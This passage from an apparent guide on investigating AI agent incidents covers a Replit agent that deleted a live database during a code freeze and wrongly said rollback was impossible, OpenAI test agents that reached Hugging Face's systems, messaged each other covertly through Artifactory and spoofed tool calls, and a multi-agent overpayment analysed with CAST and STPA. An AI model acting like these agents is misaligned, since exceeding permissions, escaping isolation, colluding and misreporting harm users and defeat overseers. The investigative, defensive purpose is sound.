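In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. By his account on social media, the agent deleted the application's live database during a code freeze, when he had told it not to change anything without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

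Lemkin could see the agent's messages, but he learned of the deletion only after it had happened. His instructions alone gave him no reliable way to intervene. The agent told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it restored the data. An investigator should likewise test what can be recovered instead of relying on the agent's answer.

No control separated the agent from the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The company also planned a mode that would let users discuss changes with the agent without it making them.

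### The OpenAI agents that left their test environment

The OpenAI security test in July 2026, in which models reached Hugging Face's systems, was harder to investigate because so many agents took part. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review which found that about 1,200 agents had used an internal installation of Artifactory, JFrog's system for storing software packages, to exchange messages they were not supposed to share. The review also found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

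Much of the agents' activity was therefore visible in transcripts, but some entries were unreliable. An investigator has to compare the transcripts with the tools' own logs. The investigator also has to read different agents' transcripts together, because one agent's transcript may not show that hundreds of others are coordinating with it. OpenAI could intervene through the network, tools and credentials it controlled. After an intrusion like this, a company can close the route and replace passwords, but can't undo the access to another company's systems. The missing control was isolation that also covered the shared internal services the agents used to communicate.

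### A payment error spread across several agents

Errors can also arise between agents that each seem to work correctly. The Five Eyes guidance describes agents that jointly approve payments but keep fragmented logs. Suppose such a system pays a supplier $4,200 when the current contract says $2,400:

| Agent | What its own log shows |
|---|---|
| Planning | Requested the contract price, then ordered payment of the result |
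| Retrieval | Found a contract and returned $4,200 |
| Execution | Received an order for $4,200 and paid it |

None of the logs shows an obvious fault. To combine them, the investigator needs a shared trace number or, as ASD's ACSC recommends, one audit log for all exchanges between agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested that combined logs could also help to model how a malfunction spreads from one agent to the next.

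The combined records show that the planning agent didn't request the current contract, the retrieval agent returned an expired one, and the execution agent received no date to check. Correcting any one of these failures would have prevented the overpayment. If the investigation blamed only the first, the other two weaknesses would remain.

For such cases, ASD's ACSC recommends CAST (Causal Analysis using System Theory), a method Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Investigators using CAST ask why the whole arrangement of people, rules and software failed to prevent the loss. They describe the loss, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part and what feedback they receive. For each person or program in the diagram, they ask what it was supposed to prevent, what it did, and why that seemed right given the information available. Finally, they look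 for weaknesses that affect several parts at once.

A CAST analysis of the $1,800 overpayment might reveal that the contracts team uploads new contracts but nobody is responsible for removing old ones. The finance manager is supposed to notice overpayments but sees only monthly totals. The developers tested each agent separately, so no test covered an expired contract passing through all three. None of these problems would appear in the agents' logs, so the investigator would have to interview staff to find them.

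STPA (System Theoretic Process Analysis) uses a similar drawing to look for problems before an incident. Analysts take each control action and ask how it could cause harm in four ways. For the order to pay a supplier, they might write:

| How the order could go wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | A valid invoice goes unpaid |
| Someone gives it when it is unsafe | The agent pays a price from an expired contract |
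| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays before the goods arrive |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | The software keeps retrying after the bank has accepted the payment |

Analysts then work out what could cause each example and add a safeguard. For the expired contract, the payment tool could refuse any price that lacks a current contract number. An extension called STPA-Sec applies the method to security, so they would also ask how an attacker could get an old contract into the search results.

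The agencies recommend these methods because many risks come from interactions between components, and local logs rarely show the whole system. The agencies give no figures on how well either method works for AI agents. Both methods take a lot of staff time, so the retailer would use CAST for serious or repeated failures and a simpler review for a single wrong refund.

### Changing the controls

In the mixer case, the retailer restores the sentence about parts to its refund policy. It also adds the price of the reported part to the approval request, so an approver sees $32 beside the proposed $320. The retailer adds the case to its weekly tests, which will show whether a later edit brings the error back. Until the agent passes these tests, a person reviews every refund on a set. ASD's ACSC likewise recommends reducing an agent's autonomy in response to failures.

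ASD's ACSC also wants organisations to prioritise reviewing high-risk incidents, including those in which a safeguard blocked an action or a person refused it. If the approver had rejected the $320 refund, the retailer would have lost nothing on the mixer and might not have investigated. The agent would then have kept overpaying on sets costing less than $200, whose refunds no approver sees.
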